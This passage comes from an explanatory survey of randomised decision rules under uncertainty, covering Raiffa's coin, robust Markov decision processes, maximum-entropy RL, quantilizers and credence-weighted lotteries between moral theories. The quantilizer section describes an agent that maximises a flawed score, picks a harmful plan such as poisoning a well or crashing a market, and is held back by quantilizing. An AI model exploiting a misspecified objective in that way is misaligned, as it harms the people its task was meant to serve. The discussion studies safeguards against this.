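Maximin also depends on the zero point of each objective's scale. If we add 10 to both utilities under objective 2, the agent should choose A half the time. If we add 30, it should always choose A, because objective 2 can no longer be the worse case. Like minimax regret, maximin ignores credences. A gardener who was 99% sure that the employer wanted vegetables would still toss a fair coin, and would expect 5 instead of 9.9.

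### Raiffa's coin

In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa used a similar coin to criticise people who avoid bets with unknown odds. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang tested his argument with two urns in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023). The first urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones. The second holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, but players don't know how many there are of each. A player can bet on white from the first urn, green from the second, or yellow from the second. Many people bet on white, which wins 49% of the time, because they don't know the chances of the other two bets.

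Raiffa's answer was to toss a fair coin, then bet on green if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. This wins half the time whether the ball is green or yellow, so it is better than a bet on white whatever the second urn contains. The gardener's coin works the same way, with the employer's wishes in place of the colour of the ball.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, objects that there are two ways to judge the coin. Raiffa fixed the colour of the ball and averaged over the two sides of the coin. But one can also fix the side of the coin first. The player then holds either a bet on green or a bet on yellow, and the odds of both are still unknown, so the coin has not helped. Saito considers both views legitimate and combines them using a number δ between 0 and 1:

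value of a lottery = δ × (worst case of the average) + (1 − δ) × (average of the worst cases).

For a gardener with no credences, tossing a fair coin to choose between beds A and B is worth 5δ, which is 5 if the gardener fully accepts Raiffa's view and 0 if the gardener rejects it.

Saito thinks the second view makes more sense if the draw comes after the toss. But the gardener's employer decided before the toss, which favours Raiffa. This doesn't settle the matter, because Zollman's objection applies here too. After the toss, a gardener who follows maximin would rather toss again, so the coin helps only someone who can commit to the result.

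The guarantee is more convincing when there are many tosses. If a firm plants 1,000 gardens and tosses a coin for each, the average value will almost certainly be close to 5, whatever the owners want. If the firm alternated the two beds instead, it might get every garden wrong, because the owners' wishes could happen to alternate too.

Kuzmics and colleagues offered some players the coin as a fourth option. The toss came after the draw, and the experimenters placed the bet, so the players could not change their minds. Some players first watched a video analysing the coin separately for each colour of ball, which was Raiffa's approach. Others watched one analysing it separately for each side of the coin, or watched both. When no coin was on offer, players learned from the videos that they could imagine tossing one.

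| Videos | Bet on white, no coin on offer | Bet on white, coin on offer | Took the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| By colour of the ball | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| By side of the coin | Not tested | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

Each group had between 44 and 60 people. Among those who saw both videos, far fewer bet on white when they could use a real coin. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that some people want to randomise but cannot commit to a toss of their own, though the researchers chose this comparison only after seeing the data. The experiment measures how persuasive people find Raiffa's argument, not whether it is right. A player who thinks green and yellow are equally likely can expect to win just as often by betting on green outright as by using the coin.

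### When one option's failure is another's success

A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choice in which each action brings a reward and affects the next situation. In the robust version, the agent knows only that the true rewards belong to some set, and it looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example in which randomising is optimal. One of two actions gives a reward of 1 every round and the other gives 0, but the agent does not know which. If it takes the first action with probability *x*, its worst-case average reward per round is the smaller of *x* and 1 − *x*, so it does best by choosing each action with probability 1/2.

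This assumes that the agent never sees its rewards. If it does see them, it needs to toss the coin only once, because it can tell from the first reward which action is rewarded. Suppose each round counts for 10% less than the one before. An agent that tosses a coin every round is guaranteed an expected total of 5, while one that tosses once and then uses what it has learned is guaranteed 9.5.

Seeing the rewards gives no advantage if every weighted average of the two reward functions is also possible. Both actions might then give a reward of 1/2, so the agent would learn nothing and get 5 whatever it did. Grand-Clément proves more generally that the best guarantee, when the set includes all such averages, is what a maximiser would get under the least favourable reward function in the set. With only beds A and B, that function gives vegetables and flowers equal weight, and both beds are worth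 5. The maximin gardener therefore behaves like a maximiser who has a credence of 1/2 in each objective and breaks the tie with a fair coin.

Randomising does not raise the guaranteed reward when the reward for each action can vary separately, because both actions then have a reward of 0 in the worst case. Tossing a coin helps the gardener only because an employer who does not want vegetables must want flowers. If the employer might want a patio instead, every bed and every lottery over beds has a worst-case reward of 0, so maximin does not favour any of them.

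An agent that can divide its resources can hedge without choosing at random. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal about investors who distrust their own estimates. As their distrust grows, the plan with the best worst case approaches an equal split of the money among all the investments. The result assumes that the investors dislike risk and distrust every estimate to a similar degree. If one investment looks reliably good, they may do better to choose it.

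An equal split involves no coin toss, so the investor never wants to toss again. The gardener's bed C has the same advantage, and it also guarantees 7 instead of the coin's 5.

### An adversary who can only raise the rewards

The square-root rule was the first of two theorems in Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 paper. The second concerns an imaginary adversary who changes the rewards after seeing the agent's policy, but not which action the agent will draw from it. The adversary picks any probability distribution *q* over the actions and replaces each reward r(*a*) with

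r′(*a*) = r(*a*) − log *q*(*a*).

Eysenbach and Levine proved that the policy with the best worst case is softmax choice with β = 1. For a single choice, the proof is short. If the agent's chances are π(*a*), the adversary wants to make the average of −log *q*(*a*) as small as possible. That average is smallest when *q* equals π, and it is then the entropy of the agent's policy. The worst case is therefore

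Σ π(*a*) r(*a*) + H(π),

which is the quantity that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises.

Suppose there are two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. Softmax choice takes the first with probability e²/(e² + e) = 73% and the second with probability 27%. The adversary's best reply is to use the same probabilities for *q*, which raises the first reward by 0.31 and the second by 1.31, so the agent gets 2.31 from either action. If the agent always took the first action, the adversary would set *q* = 1 for that action and leave its reward at 2.

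Oddly, the worst case, 2.31, is better than either of the original rewards. This is because a probability is never more than 1, so −log *q*(*a*) is never negative, and the adversary can only raise rewards. A small rise for one action also forces a large rise for the other; for example, raising the first reward by 0.1 means raising the second by 2.35. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge in an appendix that the altered rewards are all "easier" than the originals. Under the original rewards, softmax choice earns only 1.73, while always taking the first action earns 2.

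Few real doubts about an objective have this form. The agent would have to know each action's minimum possible reward, and know that when one action is close to its minimum, the other is well above its own. The gardener can make the theorem apply by starting from a reward just below zero for each bed, since each candidate objective then raises one bed's reward by about 10. Softmax choice gives the right answer, a fair coin. The coin's worst case is 5, but the theorem guarantees only about 0.69 because it also covers much worse objectives than the two on the gardener's list.

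Eysenbach and Levine tried a similar method on ten problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions. They searched for a single reward function whose softmax policy would do well in the worst case. On average, this method reached 91% of the best possible guarantee. Choosing every action equally often reached 60%, and choosing the action with the highest minimum reward reached 56%.

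The last method shows why it matters whether one applies maximin to policies or to single actions. Beds A and B each have a lowest reward of 0, so scoring them separately misses that choosing between them by coin flip has a lowest expected reward of 5.

Softmax choice is also an indirect way to solve these problems. Grand-Clément explains that when the list of reward functions is finite, a standard linear program finds the exact maximin policy. Eysenbach and Levine prove that every such policy is softmax choice for some reward function, but one way to get that function is to take the logarithm of the policy's action probabilities, which requires already knowing the policy.

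### Allowing the adversary to lower rewards

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, remove the oddity by measuring randomness differently. Instead of rewarding entropy, they penalise the agent for straying from a reference policy π₀. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)).

If π₀ gives every action an equal chance, the best policy is the same softmax as before, but the adversary can now lower some rewards as well as raise others. With two actions and β = 1, every reward in the adversary's set is log 2 (about 0.69) lower than before, and the set now includes the original rewards.

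| Chance of the first action | Original rewards | Worst case with the entropy bonus | Worst case with the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 73% (softmax choice) | 1.73 | 2.31 | 1.62 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 2.19 | 1.50 |

Compared with always taking the first action, softmax choice earns 0.27 less if the rewards are correct and 0.31 more in the worst case. Eysenbach and Levine found, oddly, that giving more weight to entropy made the policy robust to fewer reward functions. Using a reference policy reverses this, so that giving more weight to the penalty makes the policy robust to more of them.

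Under this interpretation, β limits how much the adversary can lower rewards, a meaning that the axioms for softmax choice did not give it. If the reference policy gives *n* actions equal chances, the adversary can lower any one reward by at most (log *n*)/β. A designer who thinks the reward for one of two actions could be up to 5 too high might therefore set β to (log 2)/5, or about 0.14.

But the designer would also have to accept the rest of the adversary's set. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the reductions Δ(*a*) must satisfy

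Σ π₀(*a*) exp(βΔ(*a*)) ≤ 1,

which implies that the adversary can never lower the average reward of the reference policy. The reward function may be wrong about particular actions, but it must not be too generous about the reference policy as a whole. If each reward could instead be too high by 5 independently of the others, the worst case would lower them all by 5, and the agent should simply take the action with the highest stated reward.

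Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extended their theorem to changes in the agent's surroundings. In one test, they trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. A policy from ordinary training always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the random policy used many routes and often got past. In another test, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole. When they moved the hole by 1.5 or 2 centimetres in the worst direction, only the random policy still succeeded, and neither policy succeeded with larger shifts.

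These robots had a known objective, so the tests concern doubt about facts. A robot that could detect the obstacle would do better to steer around it than to vary its route. Eysenbach and Levine also tested changes in the reward on four simulated control tasks, and the random policy did better in the worst case. However, they took the worst case from the set of rewards their theorem allows the adversary to choose from, so the test does not show how the policy would handle the mistakes designers actually make.

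### Quantilizers

Suppose the gardener scores planting plans by their expected harvest, using a formula that leaves out some of what the employer cares about. The gardener also knows which plans other competent gardeners use. Of these, 90% use a familiar layout that scores 0, and 9.9% use a better one that scores 5. The remaining 0.1% use a pesticide that scores 20 but poisons the well, so the plan is really worth −100. A gardener who maximises the score will choose the pesticide.

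Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a rule for such situations. *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a program whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what competent people do. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its probability in the trusted distribution.

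With *q* = 10%, the gardener keeps the better layout and the pesticide, which together make up exactly 10%. The better layout then has a 99% chance of being chosen, and the pesticide has a 1% chance.

The rule limits how much harm the score can overlook. Let γ(*a*) be the trusted chance of action *a*, and let *c*(*a*) be its unmodelled cost, which is never negative. The quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was, so its chances satisfy *p*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*. Multiplying by the cost and adding up gives

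Σ *p*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected unmodelled cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. In the example, the pesticide's unmodelled cost is 120, the difference between 20 and −100. The expected cost is 0.12 under the trusted distribution and 1.2 under the quantilizer, exactly ten times as much.

Among all policies that keep this guarantee for every possible cost function, the quantilizer has the highest expected score. Suppose only one action has a cost. The guarantee then requires the chance of that action to be at most γ(*a*)/*q*, and since any action could be the costly one, this limit applies to every action. The best policy within these limits gives the highest-scoring action as much chance as its limit allows, then the next highest, until the chances add up to 1, which is what the quantilizer does. Within the selected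 group, the chance of each action is proportional to how often trusted people choose it, not to its score.

A simpler rule is to draw ten plans from the trusted distribution and use the one with the highest score. This also makes no plan more than ten times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. But when there are many different plans, the chosen one is on average at about the 91st percentile of that distribution, while a quantilizer with *q* = 10% averages the 95th.

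The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If ordinary gardeners often poison wells, a limit of ten times their expected harm may be too high. A small *q* also weakens the limit, and the argument doesn't determine how small *q* should be. The limit can also grow quickly over a series of choices. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with *q* = 10%, it may make a particular harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely. Quantilizing over complete plans avoids this but requires a trusted distribution of such plans.

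### Penalties for straying from the trusted distribution

The reference-policy penalty is another way to keep an agent close to trusted behaviour. With this penalty, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to γ(*a*) exp(β × score). The table compares the two rules on the gardener's three plans.

| Rule | Familiar layout | Better layout | Pesticide | True value on average |
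|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the trusted distribution | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.4 |
| Maximising the score | 0% | 0% | 100% | −100 |
| Quantilizer (*q* = 10%) | 0% | 99% | 1% | 3.95 |
| Penalty with β = 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −100 |
| Penalty with β = 0.12 | 82% | 17% | 1% | −0.2 |

(The chances for the penalty with β = 1 are rounded.)

A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the scores, so the pesticide would still have a 1% chance if it scored 20 million. The penalty method uses the scores themselves, so an extreme score can outweigh any fixed penalty. Lowering β enough to hold the pesticide to 1% also prevents the gardener from using the better layout most of the time. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most R, the penalty method can make any action at most exp(βR) times as likely as before, but in FlowRL that factor was in the millions.

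The guarantee that Brekelmans and colleagues derive does not cover the pesticide at any value of β. It requires that the formula not overrate the trusted distribution as a whole, but the formula does so because it overrates the pesticide plan and scores the other two correctly. The quantilizer's guarantee covers any unmodelled harm, as long as trusted people seldom cause it.

In this example, however, the gardener does not need to choose at random. The gardener could ignore any plan that fewer than 5% of trusted gardeners use, then take the highest-scoring plan that remains. This rule always selects the better layout, which is worth 5. Its guarantee is nearly the same as the quantilizer's, because always choosing a plan that 9.9% of trusted gardeners use multiplies that plan's expected harm by about ten.

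The quantilizer's randomness matters when every option is rare. If trusted gardeners used a million plans equally often, any fixed choice could do up to a million times their expected harm, while the quantilizer's expected harm would still be at most ten times theirs. As with Raiffa's coin, this guarantee applies before the draw, and the plan the gardener draws may still be a harmful one.

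## Choosing between moral theories by weighted lottery

The gardener could put both possible employers on a common scale by asking what each would pay for a bed. Alice, who wondered whether she had a duty to give away her £20, has no similar way to compare moral theories. If no common scale exists, there is no expected utility across the theories to maximise, so the Bayesian argument against randomising doesn't apply. Some writers have suggested that people in Alice's position should choose between theories by lottery, with each theory's chance equal to their credence in it.

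### Why moral theories may have no common unit

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, compares weighing one moral theory's values against another's to converting currencies. We need an exchange rate between the theories' units, and moral theories rarely provide one.

Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, illustrates this with two forms of utilitarianism, one based on total happiness and the other on average happiness. Suppose 6 billion people each have one unit of happiness, and a policy would raise the population to 24 billion but halve the average. Total happiness would rise by 6 billion units and average happiness would fall by half a unit. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the policy matters 12 billion times as much on the total theory as on the average theory.

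We could instead make one unit of average happiness worth 12 billion units of total happiness, so that the theories balance in this case. But at that rate, if a policy adds 1 billion people and lowers the average by 0.1%, the gain in total happiness outweighs the loss in the average by about 83 to 1. Lloyd concludes that no rate is plausible in every case.

The book *Moral Uncertainty* argues that value can be compared across at least some moral theories. Two utilitarians might agree about humans and disagree only about whether animals matter, and it seems natural to assume that saving a human life has the same value on both views. Lloyd replies that one could equally say that human welfare matters more on the view that only humans matter. Even if the book is right about this pair, someone unsure whether to maximize total or average happiness still needs a way to choose.

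A lottery also prevents a theory from dominating just because it implies enormous stakes. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a donor who is almost sure that the best use of a donation is to save a child from malaria, but who has a tiny credence in a religion on which saving a soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life. If the donor maximises expected value and accepts these stakes, the religion can determine the donation. In a lottery weighted by credence, the religion's chance of determining the donation equals the donor's credence in it, however great the stakes it implies.

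But one can get both advantages without a lottery by always following the theory one thinks most likely, a rule known as My Favourite Theory. Supporters of the lottery therefore need another reason for sometimes following less likely theories.

### Eating meat under three rules

In the talk *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong.

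The main rival to the lottery is maximising expected choiceworthiness. An action's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it according to a given theory, and the rule averages this across theories, weighted by credence. Suppose eating meat is better by 1 unit on the permissive theory, and abstaining is better by *s* units on the strict one. Weighted by credence, the advantage of eating is 0.9 and that of abstaining is 0.1*s*, so under this rule the person should abstain if *s* is more than 9. Greaves thinks the rule would probably favour abstaining, but the answer depends on how a unit on one theory compares with a unit on the other, which neither theory specifies.

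My Favourite Theory recommends eating meat, while the lottery recommends eating it with 90% probability. The table compares the rules. Each average gain is measured relative to the worse option under whichever theory is true.

| Rule | Choice | Chance of following the true theory | Average gain if *s* = 5 | Average gain if *s* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Eat if *s* = 5, abstain if *s* = 100 | 90% or 10% | 0.9 | 10 |
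| My Favourite Theory | Eat | 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Credence-weighted lottery | Eat with a 90% chance | 82% | 0.86 | 1.81 |

If the theories share a scale, the Bayesian argument applies and the lottery is never better than the best single option. If they don't, the last two columns are meaningless, but the chance of following the true theory is still meaningful because it depends only on credences. The lottery does worse than My Favourite Theory on this measure, for the same reason that matching does worse in the die game (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

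Defenders of the lottery must therefore care about something other than being right as often as possible. They can't appeal to the size of the stakes, since the lottery ignores those too. They are left with the idea that the choice should be a compromise between the theories, or that each theory should have a fair share of influence. Fairness is a clear reason for a father to toss a coin between his two children, but it is less clear that anyone is treated unfairly when a theory is never followed.

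### Real and imaginary lotteries

The simplest proposal is called sortition. As the forum post *Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization* describes it, someone with 20% credence in Kantianism, 30% in virtue ethics and 50% in utilitarianism should pick one of the three at random, with those probabilities, and do what that theory recommends.

In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that a person unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote. They believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the person never has to draw lots.

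Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop this version under the name "proportional chances voting". In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie. She has 30% credence that pigs matter too but clams don't, which favours the linguine, and 10% that all animals matter, which favours the curry. Her remaining 20% is in a view that simply forbids pork.

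Under My Favourite Theory, Kira should choose the pork pie, although she has 60% credence that eating it is wrong. Under sortition, she would choose it 40% of the time. In the parliament, most delegates strongly oppose the pie, those who think all animals count morally also oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry.

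When there is nothing to trade, removing the lottery also removes the minority's influence. If the meat-eater's parliament has only two options to vote on, meat wins by 90 votes to 10. Majority decisions can also form a cycle. If three equally likely theories rank three options differently, the parliament may choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Newberry and Ord acknowledge this as a major defect.

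Greaves replaces the vote with a standard model of bargaining, the Nash solution. The lottery is the fallback if the theories cannot agree. If *d* is this fallback and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the credences, the theories choose the option or lottery *x* that maximises

(U₁(*x*) − U₁(*d*))^(*c*₁) × (U₂(*x*) − U₂(*d*))^(*c*₂),

where neither theory may do worse than under the fallback. Multiplying all of one theory's utilities by ten multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking of options does not depend on a common unit.

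With only two options, any change to the fallback lottery's odds that is better according to one theory is worse according to the other. The person therefore has to carry out the lottery, and has a 90% chance of eating meat. With more options, a compromise may be better than the lottery according to both theories, which would make the lottery unnecessary.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019), a longer study of the same model, also considers other fallbacks, such as the worst result each theory could get. With that fallback and two options, the bargain gives the first option the chance *q* that maximises *q*^(*c*₁) × (1 − *q*)^(*c*₂). Taking the logarithm gives *c*₁ log *q* + *c*₂ log(1 − *q*), the same expression that led Manski's planner to divide patients in proportion to credence, and it is again highest at *q* = *c*₁. As with squared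 regret, the match depends on averaging over the lottery's results before applying the curved function.

### Dividing donations by credence

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from a case that needs no lottery. Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between two moral theories, one favouring deworming pills for distant children and the other soup kitchens near her home. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credences, a response they call Proportionality. They also point to Open Philanthropy, which divides the money it gives away for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna between "worldviews", though these combine moral and factual beliefs.

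Maximising expected choiceworthiness rarely leads to such a division. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in the theory that favours deworming and 40% in the theory that favours soup kitchens. Under each theory, a dollar to the favoured charity is worth five times as much as a dollar to the other. If both theories use the same scale, a dollar for deworming has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and a dollar for soup kitchens has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, so Jane should give everything to deworming.

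To justify dividing the money, Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a market in which an agent represents each theory. The argument has three premises:

1. Each agent owns a share of Jane's money equal to her credence in its theory.
2. Each agent spends its share as its theory recommends.
3. The agents change these plans only by making agreements that benefit them all.

Jane's two agents have nothing to offer each other, so she divides the money 60/40. The argument depends mainly on the first premise, and Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that this premise makes Proportionality the default. They support it with the intuition about Jane and the idea that a morally uncertain person should look for a good compromise rather than a good gamble. Plant (2022) had earlier proposed awarding resources to theories in the same way in *Wheeling and dealing*.

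The intuition is strongest when the charities don't interfere with each other and both theories treat the donation as an especially important decision. Kaczmarek and colleagues give a case where the first condition fails. One theory favours a charity that helps people have children, and the other favours one that prevents births. If Jane has equal credence in them and divides her money equally, the two effects cancel out. Both theories also see some value in bed nets. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares given to fertility, contraception and malaria, the value of Jane's gift might be

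10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* on the first theory, and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* on the second.

An equal split between fertility and contraception is worth 0 on both theories, while giving everything to bed nets is worth 3 on both. The agents therefore agree to buy bed nets.

Lloyd's property-rights theory uses a similar market, in which agents for the moral theories can own and trade a person's working time. For instance, one agent might give up money for more of the person's career, while the other takes the money and donates it.

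In both markets, unlike in the bargain with Greaves's fallback lottery, a theory's share does not depend on its attitude to risk. Suppose a theory with 60% credence favours global health and dislikes risk, so that it values a share *h* of the money at √*h*. It then values a 60% chance of getting all the money at 0.6, the same as a certain 36%. Lloyd reports that if the other theory is neutral about risk, the bargain gives global health only half the money. He sees no reason why disliking risk should reduce a theory's share.

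### When dividing can replace drawing lots

Lloyd connects dividing the money to the lottery by imagining a separate draw for each unit. If Jane has $10,000 and draws once, one charity gets everything. If she makes a separate draw for each dollar, deworming will almost certainly get between 59% and 61% of the money. As the units become smaller, the result approaches a 60/40 split.

If every dollar does the same amount of good, a guaranteed 60% of the money has the same expected value as a 60% chance of all of it. If the first dollars do the most good, dividing the money is better under both theories. If a project needs all the money to do any good, as with a bridge, a single draw is better under both. Dividing the money also makes sense only if the projects do not undo each other's work.

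Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object to bargaining using the case where every dollar is equally valuable. Their bargaining model ranks dividing a donation and flipping a weighted coin to decide which charity gets it all equally, but they doubt that donors who like dividing their money would be just as happy with the coin. The appeal of dividing donations is therefore weak evidence for a lottery.

Greaves adds that people feel the same urge to divide their money when their doubt is purely factual, for example about which charity does more good. Lloyd accepts that dividing by habit can be a mistake. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund, for instance, often put four fifths of their savings in bonds, but put four fifths in stocks when offered four stock funds and one bond fund. Lloyd still finds that the intuition in favor of dividing survives reflection better when the doubt is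 moral than when it is factual.

Lloyd also argues that the two kinds of doubt differ when choices repeat. Good and bad luck tend to even out over many rolls of a die, which supports maximising expected value in such cases, but a false moral theory is false every time. Repeating the lottery does not solve this problem, however, because if the strict theory is true, someone who draws before each meal will do wrong at about 90% of them.

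### Choices that cannot be divided

In other choices, there is nothing to divide. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' examples, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push a man called George into its path. You have 10% credence that you should push him and 90% that you shouldn't.

Lloyd would give each theory lottery tickets in proportion to its credence, and let the theories trade tickets or make agreements before the draw. The two theories can't agree about George, so he has a 10% chance of being pushed.

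Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the same rule and a second one without a real draw. In the second, the theories bargain as if there will be a lottery, and the person takes the option that would have been most likely to win. Under this second rule, George is left alone. Kaczmarek and colleagues don't choose between the two rules. One co-author finds it plausible to randomise in such cases, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

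The rules agree when a compromise between the theories resolves the choice. In another example, floods threaten 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. On one theory the animals count equally, and on the other a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it, but all those in the other die. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries.

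| Choice | Value if the animals count equally | Value if a canary counts for a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 6 + 12 = 18 | 6 + 3 = 9 |

The ten giraffes are worth 10 on either theory. A fair draw between the two shafts is worth 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second, so both theories prefer to block neither. (Kaczmarek and colleagues value that choice at 16 and 8, which leads to the same agreement.)

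| Proposal | Does the person draw lots? |
|---|---|
| Sortition | Yes |
| Bostrom's parliament, and Newberry and Ord's version | No, the delegates only bargain as if there will be a lottery |
| Greaves's bargaining model | Yes, if the best bargain includes a lottery, as it does when two theories disagree over two options |
| Lloyd's property-rights theory | Yes, for indivisible choices, unless the theories agree beforehand |
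| Kaczmarek and colleagues' first rule | Yes, for indivisible choices, unless the theories agree beforehand |
| Kaczmarek and colleagues' second rule | No |

### Stakes and missed compromises

Sortition gives the strict theory about meat the same 10% chance whether eating meat is, on that theory, a minor fault or as bad as cannibalism. Its defenders can reply that we cannot compare stakes across theories without a common unit. But we can still compare how much different choices matter within a single theory.

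Greaves illustrates this with someone who has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality and faces two choices. They must either kill one person or let two die, and they must donate either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping needy people nearby. The donation choice matters more under utilitarianism, and the killing choice matters more under common-sense morality.

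| Plan | Utilitarian value | Common-sense value |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help locally | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help locally | −10 | 10 |

If the person draws separately for each choice, each of the four plans has a 25% chance, including the one worth −9 on both theories. A single draw for both choices avoids that plan, but the average on each theory is still 0. Under a trade between the theories, the person follows each theory on the choice that matters more to it, which gives the plan worth 9 on both.

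The trade is possible only if the person considers the two choices together. The bargaining model therefore gives different advice depending on how many choices one includes, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest including whatever the person can decide at that moment. Most people could settle both of these choices at once, though nobody can plan every choice in a lifetime.

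Sortition can also miss a good compromise within a single choice. If the gardener's two possible employers were rival moral theories, sortition, like Thompson sampling, would never select bed C. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three options with the same relative values as the gardener's beds. If failing to agree would give each theory its worst result, bargaining selects the compromise whenever the credence in each theory is between 30% and 70%.

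When the fallback is the credence lottery, however, the gardener's credences of 60% and 40% lead to a mixture of about 88% bed C and 12% bed A. The mixture includes bed A because the theory that favours vegetables ranks it highest and has the stronger fallback. So bargaining does not always eliminate the lottery, even when a good compromise is available.

Sortition can select an option that no theory prefers. Suppose one theory is indifferent about whether you punch someone and all the others forbid it. If you draw the indifferent theory, punching is as acceptable as not punching. *Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization* suggests drawing a second theory to break such ties. It also proposes a more complex random rule that never selects an option if another is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. But that rule needs a common unit for comparing theories, which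 sortition was supposed to avoid.

### How to count theories

What My Favourite Theory recommends depends on how one divides theories into versions. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If the 90% is spread equally over ten versions of utilitarianism, each has 9%, and egoism becomes the favourite. A lottery avoids this problem because the ten versions together still have a 90% chance. In softmax choice, by contrast, duplicating an option raises its total chance of being chosen.

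That protection depends on dividing the original credence among the versions. Someone who has no precise credences and gives every theory on a list an equal chance can change the odds just by splitting a theory into more versions.

Bargaining can have the same problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid it by raising each theory's gain to the power of its credence before multiplying the gains together, so two identical versions with credences of 30% count the same as one with 60%. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave out the exponents. Suppose two theories are dividing a gain of 1, and the first gets *g*. The product *g*(1 − *g*) is highest when each gets half. If we list the first theory as two identical versions, the product becomes *g*²(1 − *g*), and the first theory's gain rises to two thirds.

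A theory on which all outcomes are equally good gains nothing from any agreement, so the product of the theories' gains is always zero. Greaves notes that the bargaining model then gives almost no guidance. Someone using sortition who drew such a theory could just draw again.

### Plans that are worse on every theory

Drawing again at each choice can waste effort. Suppose a hospital is best according to one theory and a school according to the other, each building takes two years of donations, and a half-finished building is worthless. A donor with equal credence in both theories who draws once will complete one building. A donor who draws every year has a 50% chance of ending up with half of each, so a single draw is better according to both theories.

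The donor could avoid this by drawing once per project, but Gustafsson describes a problem that remains even when there is only one choice to make. Gustafsson and Olle Torpman had earlier defended My Favourite Theory, partly because it doesn't require comparisons between theories. Gustafsson's new argument concerns someone who has equal credence in two theories and is about to read an argument that will favour one of them.

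Suppose the argument will raise the person's credence in one theory to 60%. They will then choose between a bold act, worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a safe act, worth 4 on both. A person who follows My Favourite Theory always chooses the bold act. Whichever theory is true, the argument has a 60% chance of favouring it, so this plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on each theory, while always choosing the safe act is worth 4 on each.

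The same case counts against sortition. After reading the argument, the person has a 60% chance of drawing the favoured theory and choosing the bold act.

| Plan | Expected value on either theory |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | 3.4 |
| Draw a theory after reading the argument | 3.64 |
| Always choose the safe act | 4 |

The lottery does better than My Favourite Theory but worse than the safe plan, whichever theory is true. Each of these comparisons is made within a single theory, so defenders of the lottery can't dismiss the result by denying that theories share a unit of value. Gustafsson argues that, in general, the problem affects rules that don't compare value between theories, as long as their advice doesn't depend on options that are no longer available.

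The theories could avoid the loss by agreeing on the safe act before the person reads the argument. Gustafsson objects that keeping to an earlier plan means ignoring new moral evidence, and that there is no good reason to give the earlier moment special authority. Lloyd's theory can't use this solution, because it recalculates past agreements as if the person had always had their present credences and evidence. When the person has 60% credence in one theory and only two acts to choose from, it prescribes the lottery again.

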